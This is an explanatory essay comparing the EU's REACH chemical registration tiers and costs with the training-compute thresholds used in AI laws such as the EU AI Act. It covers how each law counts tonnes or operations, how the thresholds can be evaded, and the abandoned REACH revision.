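# REACH's Tonnage Tiers and Phased Deadlines Compared with Compute Thresholds for AI Training

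## What REACH and AI compute thresholds are for

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. It requires companies that make or import a chemical to gather data on its hazards and send them to a public agency. The number of tonnes of the substance a company handles in a year determines how much data it must supply and how early its first deadline fell. Some laws on artificial intelligence sort developers in a similar way, by the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. A developer takes on extra duties once that number passes a set level, called a compute threshold. Both kinds of law use a quantity that is fairly easy to establish as a proxy for danger, which is hard to establish directly.

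### The untested chemicals

Before REACH, European law classed a substance as "existing" if companies had declared it to be on the market in September 1981, and as "new" if it arrived later. Companies had to test new substances before selling more than 10 kilograms, but no such rule applied to existing ones. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that proposed REACH, there were some 2,700 new substances, while the existing ones numbered 100,106 in 1981 and made up more than 99 percent of the volume on the market. About 30,000 of the existing substances sold in volumes above one tonne.

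Governments had to prove that those older chemicals were dangerous, and the rules made this nearly impossible. A regulator could demand tests from a company only after showing that the substance might present a serious risk, which it could hardly do without test results. National authorities were working through full risk assessments of about 140 priority substances and had finished only a few. Companies had little reason to help, since every delay kept their products on sale for longer. The system also discouraged safer replacements, because a firm that invented one had to pay for tests starting at 10 kilograms, while the older substance could be sold untested by the thousand tonnes.

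Nobody knew how much harm the untested older substances were doing. The Commission reported that about 70 percent of the new substances had proved dangerous when tested. New substances are not a random sample of old ones, so this figure cannot be used as an estimate for the other 100,000, but it made the lack of testing hard to defend. So did asbestos, benzene and DDT, which governments had banned or controlled only after they caused harm. Environment ministers discussed the problem in Chester in 1998, and the white paper followed in February 2001. The EU adopted the law in December 2006, and it took effect in June 2007.

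### How registration works

REACH put old and new chemicals under one set of rules and, in the words of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2015), "reversed the burden of proof". A company must now show how people can use its substance safely, whereas previously an authority had to show that they could not.

The legal core of REACH is Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), headed "No data, no market". Where the law requires registration, a company may not make a substance in the EU or place it on the market until it has registered it. The general duty starts at one tonne a year for each company, and the law exempts waste, polymers and substances in medicines or food, among others. Within those limits, companies must register a substance even if nobody suspects it is harmful. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017)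 explains that the definition of a substance covers every type of chemical, including many that pose little or no risk. The law uses quantity to decide who must report because nobody knows which substances are hazardous before the reports arrive.

To register a substance, a company sends ECHA a dossier that identifies the substance and its uses, classifies its hazards, gives advice on safe handling, and summarises studies of its physical properties and its effects on people and the environment. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete and the fee has been paid, then issues a registration number, after which the substance can in principle circulate freely in the EU. The law provides for checking whether the contents comply with the rules in only a percentage of dossiers, so a registration number does not certify that a substance is safe.

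The European Commission designed the system to apply stricter procedures to fewer substances. It expected about 80 percent of the 30,000 substances to need only registration. Authorities would evaluate around 5,000, mainly those above 100 tonnes, by examining the data and deciding on further tests. Roughly 1,400 substances with the most worrying properties, such as causing cancer, would need authorisation, meaning specific permission for each use. Restriction, the last of the four procedures in the law's name, lets the EU limit or ban a substance.

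The duty to register falls mainly on manufacturers, which make the substance inside the EU, and importers, which are responsible for bringing it across the EU's customs border. A business that only uses the substance is a downstream user and does not register. Its duties are lighter. It must apply the safety measures that suppliers pass along and assess the risks of uses that the supplier's safety information does not cover. For example, if a paint factory in France buys pigment from a German producer, the producer registers it. If the factory instead brings in two tonnes a year of the same pigment from a supplier in India, it becomes an importer and must register the pigment itself, unless the Indian producer has appointed a representative in the EU to do so.

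Companies that handle the same substance normally register it together. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the common hazard data with the others' agreement, and they share the cost. Joint registration is meant to save money and reduce animal testing, since each toxicity test on a chemical needs to be done only once.

### Training compute

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define it as the total number of operations a computer must perform to train the model. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second.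 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

For most language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to change the parameter takes about four more.

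Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, some 53 times as many, almost entirely because the model is larger. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. The smaller model needs about a fourteenth of that threshold, and the larger one needs almost four times the threshold.

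A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, the smaller model would need about 3,800 chips running for a week, and the larger about 200,000. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so the true requirement is higher. This method is useful to a regulator because it does not rely entirely on the developer's word. A company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works.

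Neither method settles which computing to count. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, and some also use computing to generate artificial training data. The AI Act's explanatory text counts these activities towards the total. Heim and Koessler would leave them out. In their 2024 figures, fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to pre-training compute, and at most about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Downstream companies also fine-tune so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical. Their proposal keeps the count simple but misses some of what makes a finished model capable, since they also report that such refinements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in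 training compute would.

No agreed standard for measuring training compute existed when either work appeared. Heim and Koessler do not worry much about the details, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a disagreement by a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. That is a fair answer for a regulator looking at the whole field, but it will not satisfy a developer whose model is close to the threshold, because the choice of method decides whether the duties apply.

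### Choosing whom to examine first

The agencies that administer both kinds of law have more to examine than they can manage. Under the old European system, authorities tried to assess existing chemicals one by one and could not keep up, so the white paper called for resources to go to "the most relevant chemicals". But relevance depends on hazard and exposure, which authorities can't know before they examine a chemical. REACH therefore starts from the tonnage of a substance that a company makes or imports. Its recitals, the paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, treat tonnage as an indication of how much people and the environment may be exposed to the substance. REACH also spreads the registration of older chemicals over several years to avoid overloading companies and authorities.

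The worry with AI is that a capable model could help someone mount a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, or could behave in ways its developer did not intend. Finding out whether a model poses these risks takes testing, and the results can be surprising. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that accepts only exact answers can make steady improvement look sudden. Regulators face the same practical difficulty either way, because what matters is often whether the model gets the whole task right.

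Heim and Koessler acknowledge that capability tests are a better guide to danger than compute is, but the tests are harder to carry out and need a model to test. The number of users, another possible measure, is known only after release. A developer can estimate training compute while still planning the run, before it has spent most of the money and before anyone can misuse the result. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an "initial filter". In their view, crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to study its risks, and the findings should mostly determine the safeguards. They also allow for precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

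REACH divides the work in a similar way. Tonnage largely determines what a company must report, but the authorities can also select a substance because of its properties, even if companies make little of it. A first filter like this can be crude as long as a more careful assessment follows. If the later stages are weak or slow, the threshold ends up being used for a purpose it was not designed for.

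The second purpose of both thresholds is to spare those who cannot afford to comply. The European Union wrote in REACH's recitals that companies should have to assess hazards only above a certain volume, "to enable them to carry the associated burden". Heim and Koessler make the same case for compute. Large training runs are expensive, so a developer that can pay for one can presumably pay for safety tests as well. But one number may not serve both purposes, since a small importer may handle a very toxic substance, and a developer with a modest training budget may produce a model with one dangerous skill.

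REACH's drafters faced a backlog of chemicals, most of which had been on sale for decades, and officials had a fair idea of how many there were. Whoever sets a compute threshold, by contrast, has to pick a number for models that developers have yet to train, in a field where the largest training runs keep growing.

### Earlier comparisons

The analogy between chemicals and AI predates compute thresholds in law, which first appeared in a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked. Leigh Dodds explored the analogy in a February 2020 post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, described there as a thought experiment. Dodds looked at REACH and similar American legislation, and was more interested in how rivals share the work than in how companies are sorted. Under the American rules, a company that pays for safety tests can charge later entrants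 for using the results, and an arbitrator steps in if they cannot agree on a price.

Dodds proposed something similar for certain well-defined uses of AI, such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Companies would register their systems with a standard set of documents and test them by agreed protocols. They would share data, perhaps through a data trust (an institution that manages access to data on behalf of others), and split the costs of data collection and testing. After some years, others might even be able to reuse the companies' trained models, much as other manufacturers may eventually produce a medicine.

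The post acknowledges the weak points. Personal data raise privacy problems that toxicity studies do not. Some uses of AI may deserve a ban, and registering them instead would make them respectable. Sharing data is useful only if many companies need similar data, which Dodds suspected might be true of few applications. This last doubt is serious because AI systems differ even when they do the same job. Two factories that make the same chemical can rely on one toxicity study because the molecule is the same, but a good result for one developer's face-recognition system is weak evidence about another's. The developers could share a test protocol and perhaps the test data, but each would still have to run the test.

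Dodds's post is a precedent for borrowing REACH's registration and cost-sharing, but it does not discuss tonnage bands or computing power. Later comparisons appear to be rare. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper on using registers of AI models for governance, lists ECHA's introduction to REACH among its references, alongside American registration schemes for food facilities, medical devices and dangerous pathogens.

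## What is counted: tonnes per company per year and operations per model

REACH's thresholds are based on the tonnes of a substance that one company makes or imports in a year, while those in the AI laws are based on the total operations used to train one model, however long training takes. The choice of unit does much to determine who falls under each law, wherever the threshold is set. It also affects how closely the threshold tracks the danger.

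### How REACH counts tonnes

Under Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the one-tonne floor for registration applies to a substance "either on its own or in one or more" mixtures. An importer therefore has to add up the amount of each substance across all the paints, inks and glues it buys. Suppose a company imports 20 tonnes of paint containing 3 percent of a certain pigment and 10 tonnes of ink containing 5 percent. The paint contains 0.6 tonnes of the pigment and the ink 0.5, or 1.1 tonnes altogether, so the company must register the pigment even though neither product alone contains a tonne of it.

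"Company" here means a legal entity. The Chemical Industries Association's *Registration*, guidance from a British trade body, notes that legal entities are established under national law and do not normally cross borders. If a corporate group imports through subsidiaries in three countries, each subsidiary is therefore a separate importer with its own tonnage count.

REACH used to calculate yearly tonnage differently for phase-in substances, the chemicals already on the EU market when it began. A company that had made or imported such a substance for at least three consecutive years used its average over the three preceding calendar years. An importer that brought in 0.6, 0.8 and then 1.3 tonnes had an average of 0.9 and stayed under the one-tonne floor, despite exceeding it in the latest year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1692* ended this method at the close of 2019 so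 that old and new substances would be treated equally. Companies now count each calendar year separately, so one year of high sales can put a small importer over the floor.

REACH's rules are looser for finished objects. It defines an article as an object whose shape or surface determines its function more than its chemistry does, such as a chair or a cable. A company that makes or imports articles has to register a substance in them only if the total exceeds one tonne a year and the substance is meant to be released in normal use, like the fragrance in a perfumed toy. For substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, the company must notify ECHA if the articles contain more than 0.1 percent by weight and the total exceeds one tonne a year. A company that imports a thousand tonnes of cable a year containing 0.2 percent of such a substance imports two tonnes of the substance,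 so it would have to notify ECHA unless it could rule out exposure. ECHA can also require registration when it suspects that a substance is escaping from articles and doing harm, but the one-tonne condition still applies.

Laboratory research usually involves less than a tonne of a substance, which is too little to require registration under REACH. A company developing a product or process can apply for a five-year exemption for larger quantities.

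### Ten small importers and one large one

Each company counts only its own tonnes, so the same total quantity of a chemical can lead to very different duties. If ten unrelated importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a solvent a year, none reaches the one-tonne threshold for registration, and ECHA may never receive a dossier on the solvent. A single importer bringing in the same 9 tonnes would have to register. People and rivers would receive the same dose in both cases, provided that customers use the solvent in the same way.

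The duty to register also begins abruptly at the one-tonne threshold. If each of the ten companies imports another 100 kilograms, their total rises only from 9 tonnes to 10, but the number that must register rises from none to ten.

A foreign producer that supplies all ten importers could appoint one representative in the EU to take on their duties, and that representative would be responsible for the whole quantity. But the appointment is voluntary, and a producer whose customers are all below the one-tonne threshold has little reason to make it. ECHA (2012) did announce in a news alert that it would publish a total tonnage band for each registered substance, but importers below a tonne file nothing, so a total based on registrations leaves them out.

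REACH counts tonnes by company, so each firm can work out its own position from its own invoices. If the European Parliament and Council had based the floor on the total volume of a substance across the EU, a small importer would have had to pay for tests because of its competitors' sales, and it could not have known how much they brought in. However, counting by company misses exposure that many small firms create together.

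### How AI laws count operations

Training compute is counted per model, not per year, so a developer that trains a model over eighteen months counts the operations from all eighteen. If several organisations build a model together, their operations count towards a single total. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator of such a consortium as the provider, the AI Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under REACH, by contrast, five companies that split a shipment of solvent can each count their share separately.

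The European Commission (2025) has filled part of the gap in measurement standards that existed in 2024. An annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models sets out two ways of estimating training compute, from the hardware and from the model's design.

The choice of which operations to include matters more than the method of counting them. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data generation and any other work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Synthetic data can add a lot to the total. Generating a trillion tokens of training text with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8.1 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is more than the 7.2 × 10^23 needed to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, so training the smaller model on that text would more than double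 its total.

Reinforcement learning is a training stage in which a model makes many attempts at a task and is trained to favour those that score well. The recital's general wording covers this stage without naming it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, names both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler, who would leave all such later stages out of the count, point out that empirical scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute alone. Their argument that the later stages use little compute has weakened, because it rests on figures from 2024, before developers began to devote large amounts of compute to reinforcement learning.

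### Changing someone else's model

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. If each became the provider of a new model, the law would reach thousands of businesses that had made minor adjustments. The European Commission therefore published a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the changes it made and the new data it used.

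A modifier often does not know how much compute went into the original model. Freshfields reports that if the modifier can't estimate the figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. These fallback thresholds can be much stricter than the ordinary test.

| Original model's training compute | Modifier becomes a provider above | The same, if the original figure is unknown |
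|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the larger model, a company that knows the original compute figure could use more compute than the systemic-risk threshold on further training before it became a provider. If it doesn't know that figure, its limit is about a quarter as high.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does after the main training run, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, a fixed quantity rather than a fraction of the original model's compute.

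The one-third test has a gap similar to that of the ten importers. Three companies might in turn improve a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, each adding 1.8 × 10^24. The final model would have taken 1.14 × 10^25 operations in total, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, yet none of the three would have used more than a third of the original compute. Officials would have some room to respond. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the third as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model has changed significantly. The guidelines also do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

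These rules were still current in summer 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), written after the EU amended the AI Act that July, gives 10^23 operations as the indicative level for a general-purpose model and lists no changes to the compute rules.

### A yearly flow and a fixed total

A company can shed some of its duties if its tonnage falls. An importer that loses a customer, for example, may drop into a lower band the next year. *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1) deadlines* (2021), from the European chemical industry's trade association, Cefic, covers how to lower a registered band. The change is not automatic, and the 2025 edition notes that recent appeal decisions had rejected reliance on a single calendar year and called for an individual assessment.

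The number of operations used to train a model cannot fall, because the developer has already performed them, and further training only adds to the total. A model that was among the strongest in the world in 2024 keeps the same count in 2026, when many others have overtaken it. The provider can get relief from the obligations that the threshold triggers only if it persuades the Commission that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, or if the Commission raises the threshold.

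Tonnage also rises with sales, whereas a model's training compute does not change with its number of users. When sales of a chemical grow tenfold, so does its tonnage, and the law requires more data. A model that nobody uses can have the same training compute as one that a hundred million people use.

Adding up tonnage across companies makes sense for chemicals because the harm adds up. A fish is exposed to all the solvent in the water, whichever importer supplied it. AI is different where the concern is that a single model could do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each do not combine into one trained with 9 × 10^25, and the AI Act is right not to add them together. In this respect, counting by model suits the AI Act's purpose better than counting by company suits REACH's. The number of models still matters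 somewhat. If each of ten models had an independent 2 percent chance of enabling a serious attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18 percent. A threshold applied to each model separately does not account for this combined risk.

### What tonnage says about risk

The European Parliament and Council chose tonnage as an indicator of exposure, but it does not show how toxic a substance is.

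Tonnage is a rough measure even of exposure, because exposure depends so much on how a substance is used. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of a substance and converts nearly all of it into other substances inside sealed equipment, so that only 0.01 percent, or 100 kilograms, escapes. A second company imports 2 tonnes of a solvent for spray cleaners, all of which ends up in the air. The second company releases twenty times as much as the first, although it handles one five-hundredth of the tonnage.

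REACH contains many corrections to its tonnage tiers, evidently because its drafters did not think tonnage alone was enough to sort substances. Substances that exist only briefly inside a chemical process fall outside the law, and companies can submit less information about substances they convert into others under strict controls. A registrant may skip some of the more expensive tests if it shows that exposure is low. An annex exempts substances that officials already consider minimal risk, and in the lowest tonnage band the data requirements depend partly on signs of hazard.

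### What compute says about risk

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on a series of correlations. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure can do more harm. If this is correct, compute gives some indication of both hazard and exposure, whereas tonnage gives no indication of hazard.

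*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a fairly smooth relationship between compute and loss, but a much less predictable one between compute and what a model can do in practice. The relationship between compute and actual harm is weaker still, because harm also depends on who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place.

In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere, a company that develops language models for businesses, argued that capability depends on much besides compute and is a poor guide to risk. Removing duplicates and poor material from the training data, or improving the model's design, can make a model more capable without adding operations. A developer can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, or let it look things up and use software tools. Risk also depends on the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the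 work done to make it safe. Cohere contrasted compute thresholds with those for low birth weight in medicine, where doctors have good evidence linking the number to the harm.

To support the first point, Cohere listed small models that outperform large ones, such as its own Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But the number of training operations depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as many operations as training one with 176 billion on about 680 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may have been trained on far more text, so a comparison by size does not show that compute is a bad predictor. Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, since such thresholds could apply to it as a developer. Its list of other influences on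 capability is still valid.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in spring 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball contrasts compute thresholds with American banking law, which places heavier duties on banks with more capital. Banks generally have a strong incentive to grow despite those duties. Developers, by contrast, already try to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. REACH is closer to the banking case, because tonnage comes with sales and few companies would turn away customers to avoid a dossier.

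Heim and Koessler answer that a compute threshold is hard to evade. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker, less risky model. They regard better methods as gradual progress across the field, not as evasion. This argument is convincing for a single developer planning a training run now. It is less convincing for a threshold that stays fixed for years, because progress accumulates whether or not anyone intends to avoid the law.

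*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites pre-2025 research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of sixteen in three years. Performance that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 at the end of 2026, less than the 8-billion-parameter model in the example above. The estimate is old and the pace may have changed, but the Chinese company DeepSeek provides more recent evidence. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model built from V3 that performed about as well on reasoning tests as o1,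 then one of OpenAI's leading models.

Ball concluded that regulators faced two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the largest training runs, it would apply only to the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they left it alone, it would gradually cover much of the industry as computing got cheaper. The second prediction has held up well in Europe. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were about to pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments.

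The first option has a better reply than Ball allowed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that new abilities appear in the largest models before they spread. Studying those models closely gives others time to prepare defences, even if the threshold never covers the smaller developers who follow. The value of that head start depends on how long it lasts, and faster progress in algorithms shortens it.

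Under the AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model if it matches the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A model like R1 could come under the Act that way, but someone would first have to notice and assess it, and the threshold was meant to avoid that work.

### Computation after training

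A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. Cohere's list of methods already included chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 and o1 depend on it. The operations used to train such models count towards the threshold, but the extra computation for each answer, which comes after release, does not. Two customers can get quite different abilities from the same model if one allows it a few seconds and the other allows it hours.

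When a developer runs a model to write training text for another model, the operations count towards the new model's total, but they don't count towards any model's total when the developer runs the same model for a paying customer.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that a single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but the sum over all users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. This sum is the closest quantity in AI to REACH's tonnage, since it is a yearly flow that rises and falls with demand, and it gives some idea of how many people a model reaches. Heim and Koessler similarly propose combining training compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models. Neither figure exists before release, so either could only supplement the training total. A chemical importer can forecast next year's tonnage from its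 orders, but the developer of a new model may have no customers yet, and if it publishes the model for public download, it may never learn how much others use it.

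## How duties grow from tier to tier

REACH sorts companies into four tonnage bands: 1–10 tonnes of a substance a year, 10–100, 100–1,000, and 1,000 or more. A company in a higher band must supply everything the lower bands require, plus a further set of tests. AI laws generally have only one or two steps and let developers choose most of the tests.

### The tests in each band

Annexes VII to X of the REACH regulation list the tests. Annex VII applies from 1 tonne, Annex VIII from 10, Annex IX from 100 and Annex X from 1,000. In each annex, one column sets out the standard information and a second describes when a registrant may leave an item out or must go further. For example, Annex IX, as reproduced by reachonline.eu, calls for studies on soil organisms, but a registrant can omit them if the substance is unlikely to reach the soil.

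ECHA's *Practical guide for SME managers and REACH coordinators* (2016) explains the two lower annexes to small firms. Its list for the 1–10 tonne band has 21 entries. Thirteen are physical and chemical properties, such as melting point, solubility in water, flammability and the risk of explosion. Three are environmental and cover whether microbes readily break the substance down and whether it harms algae or small aquatic animals such as water fleas. The other five are about human health and cover skin irritation, eye damage, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria and the toxicity of a single swallowed dose.

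At 10 tonnes, the guide adds 12 entries, none of them physical or chemical. Companies must now find out, among other things, whether the substance quickly poisons fish, whether it harms the microbes in sewage treatment plants, how repeated doses over 28 days affect animals, and whether there are early signs of harm to reproduction. The EU has amended the annexes since ECHA published the guide, but these remain typical tests for the two bands.

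Annex IX includes tests for harm that takes longer to appear, such as a 90-day study in animals, a study of whether exposure during pregnancy damages the offspring, and long-term tests on fish and water fleas. Annex X adds a pregnancy study in a second species, a study that follows animals and their young through reproduction, and sometimes a cancer study. Annex X's environmental tests cover long-term toxicity to invertebrates, plants, sediment organisms and birds, according to reachonline.eu.

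Before commissioning a study in the two upper annexes, a company must send ECHA a proposal and a timetable. ECHA then decides whether the study should go ahead, partly to prevent needless animal testing. Earlier results help with that decision. Annex IX may require more work on how a substance binds to soil and sediment, depending on the results of the Annex VIII study. At 1,000 tonnes, a registrant proposes tests on sediment organisms if its safety assessment indicates a need. Under Annex X, companies must also think carefully before testing on birds, because by then they usually have a lot of data from mammals.

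### One substance at five tonnages

Suppose a company is the only registrant of a hazardous solvent that nobody has tested before. The table shows what the company would have to supply at five volumes. The costs are for testing alone, and each figure includes the tests required in lower bands.

| Tonnes a year | Data required | Testing cost, 2020 study | Testing cost, 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|
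| 0.8 | No registration | None | None |
| 8 | Annex VII | €37,000 | €240,000 |
| 80 | Annexes VII–VIII and a chemical safety report | €171,000 | €1.07 million |
| 800 | Annexes VII–IX and the report | €304,000 | €1.91 million |
| 8,000 | Annexes VII–X and the report | €703,000 | €4.4 million |

The figures come from Cefic's *Registering Low Molecular Weight Polymers* (2025) and are only a rough guide to the cost of testing a solvent. They are estimates for polymers with short molecules, which are still exempt from registration, and are based on the assumption that the data requirements would be similar to those for ordinary substances. The consultancies Wood and PFA-Brussels produced the lower estimates, and a third consultancy, Ricardo, produced the higher ones for Cefic, whose members would have to pay for the tests.

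The two studies' cost estimates differ by a factor of about six. Only the 2020 study provides evidence of how costs rise from band to band, because Ricardo's 2022 study produced a total, which the 2025 analysis divided among the bands in the 2020 study's proportions.

At 0.8 tonnes, the company does not have to register, but it must still classify and label a hazardous solvent and obey any restriction on its use. At 8 tonnes it needs the basic file, and at 80 it must also study repeated exposure and write a report on safe use. At 800 tonnes it also proposes long animal studies to ECHA. At 8,000 it may have to add studies of later generations, cancer and long-term damage to wildlife.

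On the 2020 figures, the cost of testing rises by about €134,000 at the second band, €133,000 at the third and €399,000 at the fourth. The last increase is more than the total cost of testing for the lower bands, but costs still rise much more slowly than tonnage. The company at 8,000 tonnes handles a thousand times as much solvent as the company at 8 tonnes but pays 19 times as much for tests. Spread over one year's volume, that is about €88 a tonne for the larger company and €4,600 for the smaller.

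Joint registration can soften this, since each company must share only the cost of the data its own tonnage band requires. A small importer does not have to help pay for a cancer study that only a 1,000-tonne producer needs. But the sole importer of an obscure chemical has nobody to share the cost of even the basic tests with.

### A lighter file for low-risk substances

REACH requires less data for some substances in the lowest band. Under the rule reproduced in reachonline.eu's *ANNEX VII*, a phase-in substance at 1–10 tonnes that does not meet the Annex III criteria needs only the physical and chemical data. The registrant does not have to provide the eight environmental and health entries in ECHA's list, but must still submit any relevant information it already has.

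Annex III defines two groups of substances that need the full set. The first is substances that computer models or other evidence suggest are likely to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or to persist in the environment and build up in living things. The second is substances with widespread uses, such as in consumer products, that are likely to pose some other health or environmental hazard.

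Very few substances have been registered with the lighter file. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) counted 9,520 substances registered at 1–10 tonnes at the end of 2019, of which only 256, or under 3 percent, had physical and chemical data alone. Another 3,520 of the 9,520 also had registrations above 10 tonnes, so at least one registrant already had to supply the toxicity data. Excluding those raises the share only to about 4 percent.

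Part of the explanation may be that qualifying takes some work. A small importer must check predictions and databases to show that its substance falls outside the criteria, and it may then find toxicity data that it has to submit anyway. The concession also excludes substances that were new to the market after REACH began, however harmless they appear.

### The chemical safety report

From 10 tonnes, a registrant must also assess how people can use the substance safely and record this in a chemical safety report. The registrant examines the substance's hazards, including whether it persists and accumulates. If the substance is hazardous, the registrant then estimates how much workers, consumers and the environment will be exposed to it in each use, and describes the precautions that keep this exposure low enough. Suppliers pass these descriptions, called exposure scenarios, to their customers.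 If the substance is not hazardous, the report stops at the hazard assessment, according to a slide in the Council of the EU's *Regular REACH requirements* (2025).

Below 10 tonnes, customers get only general safety advice and have to work out the rest for themselves. The Commission's review estimated what this costs for the most worrying low-volume substances, those that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. In the middle scenario, a substance has two uses with 30 customers each, and every customer spends €2,500 on its own assessment under workplace, product and waste laws, for a total of €150,000 per substance. The total is €30,000 in the low scenario and €700,000 in the high one.

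A safety report would cost the supplier much less. In Britain, which kept a version of REACH after leaving the EU, an assessment for such a substance at 1–10 tonnes costs an estimated £17,000 or so on average. Customers would still have some work to do, so the report would save less than the full €150,000. But if these estimates are roughly right, exempting small suppliers from the report moves the work to their customers, who repeat it many times over, rather than removing most of the burden.

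### The abandoned revision

The European Commission spent more than five years preparing a revision of REACH that would have made the lowest band much more demanding. According to a meeting note in ToxicDocs, an online archive of documents on toxic substances, officials planned to require more data at 1–10 tonnes and to extend the chemical safety report to that band. National Law Review described one option as merging Annexes VII and VIII, so that a company with 1 tonne would face the same testing requirements as one with 10. H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision* (2025) reported that draft documents from April 2025 also proposed deleting Annex III and limiting registrations to ten years.

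Merging the annexes would have been expensive. The Commission's review found 5,744 substances with full registrations at 1–10 tonnes and none at higher tonnages. If each had needed the extra tests, the total would have been about €770 million at the 2020 estimate of €134,000 per substance, and nearly €4.8 billion at the 2022 estimates. Both totals probably overstate the cost, because they use estimates made for polymers and assume that companies have none of the extra data. Still, they show why small chemical firms paid attention to the idea of a merger.

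The Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version of the plan in September 2025, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). On 27 April 2026, Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal. She said that reopening REACH was inappropriate when companies needed legal certainty.

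The four bands and the lighter file remain for now, but small importers could still face heavier data requirements. The Commission can amend the annexes through a committee procedure, without a new law, and National Law Review lists more data for low tonnages among the changes the Commission could still propose. Extending the safety report to smaller tonnages would be harder, because its 10-tonne threshold is in Article 14 of the regulation itself, and REACH provides for a legislative proposal if the Commission wants to lower it. In *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (September 2026), Lorusso wrote that it was not yet clear which changes the Commission would take forward.

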